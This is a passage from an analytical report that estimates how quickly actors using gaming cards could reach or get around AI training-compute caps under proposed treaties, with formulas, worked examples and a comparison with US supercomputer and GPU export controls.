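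The central rate falls between Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7. It is based on the assumption that help from existing AI systems roughly makes up for the loss of large experiments. That assumption seems more plausible under a freeze than under MIRI's draft. Under the draft, a rate nearer 2 would be reasonable if the research restrictions worked even moderately well.

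The high rate matches the 2025 estimate of sixfold a year. It is also close to the rate that would result if AI systems doubled the pace of progress from a central rate of 2.5-fold a year, since two years' progress in one would give a factor of 6.25. Sixfold yearly growth for a decade would mean a 60-million-fold gain, which no existing evidence supports, so the high rate is most useful for the first few years of a treaty.

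## Calculating the crossing date

The crossing date is the date at which a given actor's uncovered compute becomes sufficient for a given training run. A group with $1 million to spend on gaming cards could match the ability of a model like Grok 4 in about five years if hardware and training methods both improved at the central rates, or in about 24 years if only hardware improved. Both estimates come from the same short formula, and most disagreements about how long a cap would last are about its inputs.

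### The formula

years to crossing = ln(FLOP required / FLOP available now) / (h + a + b)

ln is the natural logarithm. The FLOP required is the size of the target run. The FLOP available now is the amount the actor could perform in a single run, assumed to last a year, on hardware it could obtain today. For a buyer, that is the number of cards multiplied by their speed, utilisation and running time. For an actor using other people's machines, it is the total FLOP those machines could perform in the run, multiplied by the usable fraction.

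The letters below the line are yearly growth rates:

- h is the growth in the computing power that a dollar buys.
- a is the growth in training efficiency from better methods.
- b is the growth in the actor's budget.

All three are continuous rates, each equal to the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Growth of 30% a year gives ln 1.3 = 0.262, and a 2.5-fold yearly gain gives ln 2.5 = 0.916. A constant budget adds zero.

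Whether to include a depends on the target. A legal cap limits the number of operations, and better methods don't help anyone perform more of them, so a is zero. If the target is the ability of a model from before the treaty, a belongs in the sum and usually dominates it. The hardware term is different because cheaper hardware lets more people train a model with a given number of FLOP but doesn't make that model any more dangerous (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

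The formula gives the date when the run could start. The finished model would arrive a year later.

### A worked example

The group with $1 million can buy 500 RTX 5090s, which can do 10^24 FLOP a year. Its target is a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times its yearly capacity. The natural log of 500 is 6.21.

With hardware gains of 30% a year and nothing else:

6.21 / 0.262 ≈ 24 years

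If methods also improve 1.5-fold a year:

6.21 / (0.262 + 0.405) ≈ 9.3 years

If they improve threefold a year:

6.21 / (0.262 + 1.099) ≈ 4.6 years

The group would actually perform 5 × 10^26 operations only in the first case. In the last case, its $1 million would buy 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year by the crossing date, and better methods would make each operation equivalent to about 150 of today's. Under a treaty with MIRI's limit, the group would use about three times the cap to train a model that would take 500 times the cap with today's methods.

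Actual training costs have fallen at about the speed this example assumes. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. These rates include improvements in both hardware and methods. At those rates, a 500-fold gap would close in 4.7 to 5.4 years. The central rates of 30% and 2.5-fold a year combine to 3.25-fold, which would close the gap in 5.3 years.

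### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that growth continues at a constant rate until the crossing date. Suppose hardware improves by 30% a year for ten years and then stops. The group's $1 million would then buy 14 times as much computing power as today, or 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year. The group would still need 36 times more, and hardware alone would never close that gap. The 24-year estimate in the example therefore requires hardware to keep improving at 30% a year for the whole period, which nobody can guarantee.

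When growth rates change, the crossing comes when the sum of each year's continuous growth rate reaches the natural logarithm of the gap. If hardware improved by 50% a year for three years, as factories switched from AI chips to consumer products, and by 15% a year after that, hardware alone would take 39 years to close the 500-fold gap, with about 36 of those years at the slower rate.

Without a treaty, the target grows too, so its growth rate has to be subtracted from the denominator of the formula. If the target grows faster than the actor's compute, the actor never catches up. Epoch AI's estimate of five and a half years for internet training runs matches this calculation. With internet runs growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, a 2,000-fold gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes in ln 2,000 / ln 4 = 5.5 years. If a freeze stopped the frontier and internet runs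 kept growing 20-fold a year, they would need only 2.5 years. But that growth would have to come mostly from new participants, and a 2,000-fold increase is near the top of the range that Epoch AI considers possible.

The hardware term also disappears for anyone who obeys MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters. Because the limit applies to total speed, such a cluster would stay at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year. If methods improved at the central rate of 2.5-fold a year, it could still match today's 10^27-FLOP models after about nine years. The training run would need approval because it is above 10^22 FLOP, but it would be well below the cap.

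All of these dates are for training from scratch. Someone who can download a suitable open model doesn't need to do that, so the relevant limit is the one on further training. Proposals count such training differently. Under the rules in *Keep the Future Human*, the total for a fine-tuned model includes the FLOP used to train the original, so any further training of a model already at the limit would exceed it. Scher and colleagues count only the new training but set a lower limit for it.

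### Two caps and three actors

The table applies the formula to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, and to a freeze at 10^27 FLOP. Each cell gives the years to crossing at the low, central and high rates, assuming fixed budgets. The first two results columns include only hardware growth, at 15%, 30% or 50% a year, because a cap is measured in operations. The last column also assumes that methods improve by a factor of 1.5, 2.5 or 6 a year.

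| Actor | FLOP in a year now | Reach 10^24 FLOP | Reach 10^27 FLOP | Match the ability of today's 10^27-FLOP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with $10,000 | 10^22 | 33 / 18 / 11 | 82 / 44 / 28 | 21 / 10 / 5 |
| Volunteer network | 1.2 × 10^24 | now | 48 / 26 / 17 | 12 / 6 / 3 |
| Company or state with $100 million | 10^26 | now | 16 / 9 / 6 | 4 / 2 / 1 |

The volunteer network from the earlier example could use one part in 8,000 of the computing power in a year's graphics cards. The $1 million group has nearly the same dates because it starts with almost as much compute. The third actor could buy 50,000 RTX 5090s, which would draw about 29 megawatts and could reach 10^24 FLOP in four days.

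Two of the three actors could already reach MIRI's cap, so how long it limited them would depend on detection rather than hardware growth. The network's crossing date of "now" is less certain than the company's, because it assumes that 1% of a year's cards would be available. A network that attracted only as many people as Pluralis-8B did would have less than 10^23 FLOP a year and would need at least nine years of hardware progress at the central rate to reach 10^24.

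A freeze would hold much longer if the aim were only to stop people from performing 10^27 operations. Even the actor with $100 million would need about nine more years at the central rate. An actor with $1 billion could buy enough cards today, but would need almost 300 megawatts to run them.

Matching the ability of today's frontier models is much easier. The central dates in the last column range from two to ten years. If the research restrictions in MIRI's draft slowed progress in methods from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, the central dates would become 12 years for the hobbyist, 7 for the network and 2.4 for the actor with $100 million.

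The hobbyist's dates in that column are probably too early, because the formula leaves out memory. Five RTX 5090s have 160 gigabytes of memory. If memory per dollar grows by 11% a year, $10,000 would buy about 450 gigabytes after ten years, enough to train a model with about 28 billion parameters by ordinary methods. Nobody knows whether a model that small could match a frontier model of 2026.

### Which input matters most

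The next table again uses the group with $1 million and the 5 × 10^26 target. With central rates and a fixed budget, the group crosses that target after 5.3 years. Each row changes only one input from this case.

| Input | Range | Years to crossing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in methods | 1.5-fold to sixfold a year | 9.3 to 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Compute available now | 16 times lower to 16 times higher | 7.6 to 2.9 | 4.7 |
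| Budget growth | none to 50% a year | 5.3 to 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Hardware gains | 15% to 50% a year | 5.9 to 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Size of the target | 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.9 to 4.7 | 1.2 |

The crossing date depends far more on how fast methods improve than on any other input, yet this speed is among the least certain inputs. Researchers have measured the hardware rate far more carefully, but it changes the date by only about a year.

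*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and checked how many researchers could have developed under various limits on total operations or hardware. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, so a forecast for a treaty without research restrictions should not assume the low rate.

The factor of 16 in the second row is the error that would result if all four parts of the usable fraction were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction. At the central rates, growth is fast enough that a tenfold error in an actor's compute or the size of the target changes the crossing date by only two years.

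This is no longer true if methods stop improving and only hardware advances, because a tenfold error then changes the date by almost nine years. The rate of hardware improvement also becomes the most important input. At 15% a year, the crossing happens after 44 years, and at 50% it happens after 15. Forecasts of when someone will reach a legal cap are therefore much more sensitive to errors than forecasts of when someone will match a given ability.

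Fast budget growth could matter as much as methods. Frontier companies' training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A secret group whose budget grew that fast from $1 million would cross after 2.6 years, when it was spending about $25 million. Such growth would be easier for a state programme than for private offenders, who have to hide both the money and the machines.

### How long a patient actor would train

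The tables assume one-year runs, but a year is not always the best choice. Sevilla and colleagues' rule that the best run lasts 1/g years, where g is the total growth rate, has a short proof. If the budget buys C₀ FLOP a year today, a run from start date S to deadline T achieves

F = C₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

To find the best start date, take the derivative with respect to S and set it to zero:

C₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

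T − S = 1/g

Waiting one more day to start a training run makes the hardware slightly faster but shortens the run by a day. If the run is long, the lost day is a small fraction of it, so waiting increases the total computation. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years, and waiting any longer reduces the total.

If hardware improves by 30% a year and training methods don't improve, the best length for a training run is 1/0.262 = 3.8 years. If methods also triple in efficiency every year, the best length falls to about nine months. Companies are close to that limit today. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projects that it will reach nine months around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

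Rising budgets also favour a shorter run if the actor has to buy everything at the start. In Sevilla and colleagues' original figures, rising budgets cut the best length from 3.6 years to nine months. An actor who can add hardware during the run, such as a volunteer network that accepts new machines at any time, has less reason to delay starting until its budget grows. If only hardware improves, the best length for such an actor is again 3.6 years. If methods improve as well, growing budgets still shorten it, from 1.2 years to about ten months, because the actor largely has to choose a training method at the start. The risk that a sudden advance makes a long project obsolete is another reason to prefer shorter runs.

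Run length affects the crossing date in two ways. A longer run needs less computing power, so it can start sooner, but it also takes longer to finish. For a run of L years:

years to a finished model = ln(FLOP required / (C₀ × L)) / g + L

For the $1 million group and the 5 × 10^26 target, this gives:

| Yearly progress | Best run length | Finished model after a one-year run | Finished model after the best run |
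|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 30% | 3.8 years | 24.7 years | 22.4 years |
| Hardware 30%, methods 1.5-fold | 1.5 years | 10.3 years | 10.2 years |
| Hardware 30%, methods threefold | 9 months | 5.6 years | 5.5 years |

Choosing the best run length saves only about two weeks when training methods improve quickly, but 2.3 years when they don't improve at all. In the second case, the run also starts five years earlier, after 18.6 years instead of 23.7, so an estimate based on one-year runs would put the start of the illegal training several years too late.

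Willingness to train for longer makes a larger relative difference under a low cap. A group with $200,000 can buy 100 RTX 5090s and do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year. To reach 10^24 FLOP in a one-year run, it would have to wait six years for better hardware, and would finish after seven. If it bought the cards today and ran them continuously, it would finish in five years. The fastest plan, waiting one year and then training for 3.8 years, would be only slightly quicker, because the delay for a group this close to the cap comes mainly from the length of the run.

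### Published estimates of how long limits last

Several groups have made similar calculations, mostly by assuming that past trends continue. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, the 500-fold gap in the worked example would close in four and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses yearly gains of 1.3-fold in hardware and threefold in methods, which multiply to almost the same rate. It calculates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later, so the amount of monitored hardware has to grow or be large from the start.

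Scher and colleagues calculate that if the FLOP needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored must also shrink threefold a year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below two H100s after two years. After about four years, it would equal a single RTX 5090, which has roughly a fifth of an H100's speed. Reaching that point would take almost five years at the central rate of 2.5-fold, and almost eleven at the low rate. A treaty that started with MIRI's hardware limit but left research unrestricted would therefore probably have to monitor individual gaming PCs within about five years to keep the same level of protection.

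Barnett is more pessimistic, and thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That is easier to defend at the top of the range of estimates Barnett cites, where methods improve 60-fold a year and the 500-fold gap closes in 17 months. At the bottom, where methods improve threefold a year, the gap takes 4.6 years to close. Barnett also argues there is no clear point of no return. The formula can't solve this problem, because it gives a date for matching a known model, and nobody knows which model would be the first dangerous one.

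Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, look at the size of the gap instead. They compare the best models with "meek" ones, whose developers never spend more than $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold), but spending on the best models also grows 3.57-fold a year. For a model trained with C effective FLOP, they use this scaling law for its error in predicting text:

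error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The second term is error that no amount of training can remove. Each further increase in computation reduces the first term by less. The leaders' advantage grows at first, then peaks and declines, even though their lead in computation keeps growing. With these growth rates, the peak comes a little over three years after $1,000 stops being enough for a leading model. Under an older scaling law, it comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when leaders have a large advantage a "governance window", in which rules can focus on a few companies. They conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to keep frontier abilities from spreading everywhere.

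A freeze would make the gap close faster, because the leading companies' compute would stop growing. Suppose these companies train at 10^27 FLOP and the $1 million group starts at 10^24. The group's hardware and methods both improve at the central rates, while only the companies' methods improve. After five years, the companies would still have about 270 times as much compute, but by the formula above the difference in error would have fallen by about two thirds, from 0.134 to 0.047.

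The practical meaning of a small difference in error is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues admit that tiny differences may hide large gaps in ability, especially in competition or when models learn from their own attempts instead of human text. Their evidence is mixed. Models that cost about the same to run had nearly caught up with the best ones on a standard test, but when the researchers compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing.

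A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether models with small budgets catch up depends on how ability is measured. If the score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, they eventually do. If it has no maximum, they catch up only if the score grows extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log(log C). Chess programs illustrate both cases. More compute may keep making them stronger for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human, so the extra strength is of no use for beating humans.

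They argue that compute controls only delay abilities of the first kind. Some dangers probably work this way, for instance if a model only has to be good enough to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. For these dangers, the crossing date is the right thing to calculate, and better models elsewhere don't change it. The companies' lead matters more for dangers that depend on who is ahead, as when attackers and defenders both use AI to search for software flaws. If both sides had the same methods, a 1,000-fold lead under a freeze would shrink only as fast as hardware improved, and would take 26 years to disappear at the central rate.

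### Common errors

Better methods can be counted either as a threefold yearly fall in the FLOP required or as a threefold yearly rise in the actor's effective compute. It is easy to count them both ways by mistake, which gives 2.5 years for the worked example instead of 4.6.

Falling prices can cause the same mistake. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on various tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year. This is the price of running models, not training them, and its decline also reflects cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the decline due to better methods is only about threefold a year. Someone who took fivefold as the yearly gain from methods and then added 30% for hardware would put the crossing at 3.3 years.

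Mixing number formats can be just as misleading. Nvidia's highest advertised speed for the RTX 5090 is 16 times its speed for the 16-bit arithmetic used here. Using the advertised speed would make the calculated crossing date 2.4 years earlier at the central rates, and more than ten years earlier if only hardware improves. The growth rate also has to match the format, because a rate that includes gains from switching to formats with fewer bits will overstate progress for anyone who has already switched.

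Scher and colleagues' treaty counts a training run either in 16-bit equivalents or in the operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. But its limit on clusters multiplies speed by the number of bits, so an H100 counts the same at 8 bits as at 16. A cluster that switches from 16 to 8 bits therefore reaches the training cap about twice as fast without counting as a larger cluster.

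The largest errors come from comparing a world total with one actor's run. The graphics cards shipped in a year could do 10^28 FLOP in the following year, ten times the limit under a freeze. With hardware growth of 30% a year, the formula would put the crossing almost nine years in the past. Multiplying the total by the usable fraction, 1/8,000, moves the crossing date to 26 years in the future.

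## Learning from supercomputer export controls

The United States has tried to maintain a limit on computing power while hardware kept improving. In 1991 it agreed with Japan on special export conditions for any computer faster than 195 million operations per second. By January 2002 companies could sell computers almost a thousand times as fast to China and Russia without a licence. The limit had risen about 90% a year, far faster than the central rate of 30% a year for the computing power a dollar buys. Researchers advising the government devised a test for such limits that also works for a training cap.

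### Eight limits in eleven years

Western governments began coordinating restrictions on sales to communist countries in 1949. For computers, the main aim was to slow those countries' work on nuclear weapons, code-breaking and anti-submarine warfare. According to *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), nearly every computer needed export approval until the mid-1980s, when personal computers became too numerous to track. The US government dropped the requirement for the first personal computers in January 1985. For supercomputers, the United States and Japan, the other main supplier, kept a shared list of about ten models, which they replaced with a speed threshold in 1991.

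The export controls rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a machine's hardware. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers. An iPhone 12 does nearly 60 times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed, though on shorter numbers.

The table shows the limits for the countries that most worried the US government, apart from a few under near-total bans. From 1996 this group had about 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The first two limits defined a supercomputer, and the later ones set the speed above which a sale needed a licence. The early figures come from Goodman and colleagues, and most of the later ones come from Commerce Department documents such as *High Performance Computers* and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement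 of January 10, 2001* (2001).

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | 2 years 8 months |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 year 11 months |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 3 years 6 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 5 months |
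| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 4 years |

The limit set in August 2000 shows how quickly a numerical limit could go out of date. Officials expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000. The Federal Register (2000) called this "a realistic and enforceable control level", but the government tripled it five months later.

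In 1991, the year of the first numerical limit, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

In February 2006 the government also stopped measuring computers in MTOPS. The new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), which does not convert directly into MTOPS.

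### A test for a limit

Goodman and colleagues begin with three conditions. Some important military task must need a fast computer, some country of concern must be able to use one for that task, and the computers must have features that make control possible. If all three hold, a sensible limit lies between two speeds:

fastest uncontrollable computer < limit < slowest computer that an important military use needs

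The lower bound is the speed that a determined buyer can get despite the controls, or the speed that countries of concern can reach with machines they build themselves, if that is higher. A limit below the lower bound burdens sellers without stopping anyone, while a limit above the upper bound lets buyers have the machines that the policy is meant to deny them.

Whether a computer is controllable is partly a matter of judgement. Small, cheap machines are harder to control, especially if dealers sell them by the thousand and owners can upgrade them without the manufacturer's help. Resale also makes them harder to track. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a successful model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships. Their examples in 1995 were servers with many processors, such as Silicon Graphics' Challenge series. A buyer could get a small version below the limit for a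 few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors.

The upper bound came from American specialists, who were asked for the least powerful computer that would do each job. Their answer often depended on how quickly the job had to be done. For example, a system tracking an incoming missile has to produce results in seconds.

Both bounds move. The lower one rises as the computers on the market improve. The computing power needed for a given task gradually falls as algorithms improve, much as better training methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability. In the 1990s, new and more demanding military uses also kept appearing, so the government still had something to protect after it lost control of the older ones.

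### Applying the test to the 1996 revision

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. One group of military uses, which included developing underwater sensors and processing radar images, began at around 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

The best range for the limit in 1995 was therefore 4,200 to 7,000. A limit near the top would give up control over very few uses that could still be controlled, and would last longer than one near the bottom.

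In January 1996 the government set the threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000, in line with the test. It set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000, less than half the speed judged uncontrollable in the study.

The civilian limit was sound when it took effect, but the study forecast that the lower bound would pass it during 1997. The government kept the limit until July 1999, then raised it to 12,300. The new limit was probably out of date within months, because the study also forecast that the lower bound would exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least once a year.

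By then the range of useful limits had narrowed. Most of the computing needed for nuclear weapons and code-breaking, the traditional reasons for the controls, was already uncontrollable in 1995. In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer still considered the controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly hard to name a use that strongly met all three conditions.

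### What the auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the evidence behind these decisions for years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objects that the 1995 study never showed that the computers were uncontrollable. The study did not calculate what control would cost, and its estimate of the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. It also looked only at what American forces did with fast computers, because the government had too little information about other countries. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at 2,000 for military buyers.

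The auditors also found that looser rules cut the number of licences for computer exports from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997 and left exporters to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

GAO's main complaint in *Export Controls* (2000) was that the controls were ineffective because they applied to single machines, while buyers could link many ordinary ones. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. The President's report to Congress omitted this and discussed only 22 of the 172 military uses known to run on computers below the new limit.

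The next increases had similar weaknesses. The government raised the limit to 190,000 after a request from an industry group, and told Congress that ten companies would soon sell computers of that speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials again could not document how they had chosen that year's new limit. The Defense Department replied that the technology changed too fast for anyone to analyse every military use.

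GAO faulted the government both for keeping limits that buyers could get around with clusters and for raising limits without good reason. The two criticisms are compatible, because a cluster is not a perfect substitute for a single fast machine. Scientists at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a stand-alone supercomputer. The State Department, however, thought that clusters had made export controls pointless. GAO said the 2002 increase would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves.

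### The Power Mac G4

In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that started at $1,599. Its processor could do four 32-bit calculations at once, which put it above 2,000 MTOPS. Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine and boasted that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

The real rules were milder. A rule change four weeks before the launch had raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS (Federal Register, 1999), so an ordinary customer in China or India could buy a G4 without a licence, though military buyers needed one. But a 1998 law required the seller to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to such a country, and gave the government ten days to object. The law also required officials to visit every exported computer above that speed, which was reasonable for supercomputers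 but absurd for desktops.

The government had already decided to raise the figure from 2,000 to 6,500 when Apple released its computer. But the same law made the government wait about 180 days after telling Congress, so the old figure stayed in force until January 2000.

The G4, a consumer product, fell under export controls because the limit was outdated and the safeguard against hasty changes had delayed an update. According to the 1995 study's figures, computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS had been uncontrollable for at least four years, so the G4 did not give foreign armies a dangerous new capability.

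### The RTX 4090

In October 2023, the Commerce Department set a similar limit on gaming hardware when it tightened its rules on selling AI chips to China. The rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt unless they scored 4,800 or more.

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, could perform about 661 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of roughly 5,300. Two months later the company released the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer processing cores and a score just below the threshold. Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 and the Chinese RTX 5090 D about 4,750.

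A limit on each chip does little to stop someone who can buy more chips. If the slower card loses the same share of its speed in every format, about 700 could replace the 500 RTX 5090s that would reach MIRI's cap in a year. Chinese workshops also moved the processors from RTX 4090s onto boards for AI servers, some with twice the original memory.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its rules. In April 2025 it began to require licences for some chips with fast memory, and that August Nvidia released another version of the RTX 5090 D with a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth. In January 2026, less than two and a half years after the October 2023 rules, the Commerce Department loosened its policy on data-centre chips. It had normally refused licences for China, but now agreed to consider individual applications for chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times the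 2023 threshold. This let Nvidia apply to sell its H200, which scores about 15,800.

The 4,800 threshold for gaming cards was also likely to cover more products over time. The second-best card, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600, up from 3,100 for the RTX 4080 of 2022. At that pace, its successors would cross the threshold around 2029.

### Applying the test to a training cap

For a training cap, the lower bound is the largest run that one actor could complete on uncovered hardware. In one year, the group with $1 million could complete a run of about 10^24 FLOP, and an actor with $100 million could complete one of about 10^26 FLOP. Gaming cards have every feature that made computers uncontrollable in 1995. They are small, cheap, sold by the million, and easy to resell or add to.

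The upper bound is the size of the smallest training run that would produce a dangerous model, and nobody knows that size. In the 1990s, specialists could say how powerful a computer their work needed because they were already doing that work.

Suppose the upper bound is 10^27 FLOP today, about the size of a frontier run. Against the group with $1 million, a useful cap would then lie between 10^24 and 10^27. Better hardware raises the lower bound and better training methods lower the upper one, so at the central rates the gap closes after

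ln 1,000 / (0.262 + 0.916) ≈ 5.9 years

The two bounds would meet at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so only a fixed cap at that level would stay between them for the whole period. MIRI's cap of 10^24 is at the lower bound now and would soon be below it. A freeze at 10^27 would soon be above the upper bound, because companies could legally train dangerous models as their methods improved.

Against an actor with $100 million, the gap is only tenfold and closes in two years. If a run of 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, no cap passes the test against that actor even today.

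Export officials could respond to better hardware by raising their limit, because new military uses kept appearing at higher speeds. Raising a training cap would not help in the same way. The range for a training cap narrows mostly because its upper bound falls as methods improve, so a cap meant to prevent a particular ability would have to fall too.

### How well the comparison holds

The limit rose faster than hardware alone would have forced it to, because the government also wanted to help American companies sell computers. Several of the ten manufacturers the government named in 2001 had no plans to make a computer of 190,000 MTOPS, partly because they saw little demand. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about 3% to 6% of the 190,000 MTOPS limit. Those desktops had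 only just caught up with the civilian limit of 1996.

A worldwide treaty would remove one source of this pressure, since no country could sell what another had promised to withhold, but chip companies and AI developers would still have an interest in a higher cap. Countries would also find it hard to agree on changes. The United States raised its export limit in 2002 without the consent of the 32 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls, and State Department officials feared that this would make later agreements harder.

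Export rules govern sales across a border rather than how people use their machines, which is what a training cap governs. After a sale, American officials could check where a computer was but not what it was running, and China sometimes refused them entry. Treaty inspectors inside a data centre could monitor use much better. MIRI's limit on clusters also closes the legal gap that GAO found, because it covers linked gaming cards. But enforcing that limit would be harder than checking an export, because there might be no shipment to inspect.

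A limit on computing speed could prevent some military uses altogether, because a radar computer that takes a week to process an image is useless. But a slower AI training run still produces a model, even if it takes a year instead of three months.

Export controls and the treaty also have different goals. Goodman and colleagues counted export controls as a success if they made rivals spend more or wait longer, because the United States only needed to stay ahead. A treaty to prevent superintelligence would also benefit from delay, but it would fail as soon as anyone built superintelligence.

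The older history is more encouraging for a high cap. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which hostile countries secretly obtained Western supercomputers during the Cold War. Those machines were few and large, cost tens of millions of dollars, and usually needed the manufacturer's engineers to install them. A cluster that could do 10^27 FLOP in three months would be at least as conspicuous. Five hundred gaming cards in a warehouse, however, are more like the servers that Goodman and colleagues had already given up on controlling in 1995.

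## Choosing how to keep a cap meaningful

At the central rates, the group with $1 million of gaming cards could match the ability of Grok 4 after 5.3 years. Governments could postpone that date in several ways, some of which would delay it far longer than others. The table shows how each would change the date. The sizes of the effects are assumptions.

| Response | What it changes | Assumed effect | Years to crossing |
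|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.3 |
| Lower the cap every year | Size of legal runs | Cap falls 2.5-fold a year | 5.3 |
| Test models | Knowledge of what legal models can do | None on a secret run | 5.3 |
| Prevent fast links between gaming cards | Usable fraction | Group loses 70% of its compute | 6.3 |
| Stop consumer chips from improving | Hardware growth | From 30% a year to zero | 6.8 |
| Register gaming cards | Compute available now | Group gathers 50 cards instead of 500 | 7.2 |
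| Restrict research on training methods | Growth in training efficiency | From 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year | 9.3 |

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a falling cap in *Time* magazine in 2023. Governments would set a ceiling on training compute and lower it over the years to make up for more efficient algorithms. If algorithms improve at the central rate, the cap would have to fall 2.5-fold a year.

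Lowering the cap would offset improvements in training methods, so the best model anyone could legally train from scratch would stay about as capable as on the first day. Under a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP, a legal run after five years would be equivalent to a run of about 10^29 FLOP with today's methods.

A falling cap restrains only people who obey it, so it does not delay a group training in secret. Compliance could also become impossible to check. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22 in five years, and by then about $2,700 of gaming cards could complete a run of that size in a year. A cap that started at 10^27 could fall for longer before this happened, because it would take seven and a half years to reach 10^24.

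Governments have accepted limits below what they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But that treaty listed the ships in advance, while a cap that is lowered as training methods improve has no obvious lower limit.

Companies would probably resist. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP for US safety rules. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said the cutoff would burden smaller developers and could favour richer ones. He was objecting to safety requirements, and a ban at that level would burden developers much more.

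### Covering more hardware

Yudkowsky also wanted governments to track every graphics chip sold. Under MIRI's draft, they would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An order for five RTX 5090s is over this threshold. If the top gaming card gets 30% faster each year, a single card will exceed it after about six years, and the rule would then cover ordinary gamers without anyone amending it.

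Registering graphics cards reduces the computing power that a group can gather unnoticed. If the group could get only 50 cards instead of 500, it would cross almost two years later. A tenfold cut may be optimistic, because people already own tens of millions of cards and can sell them privately.

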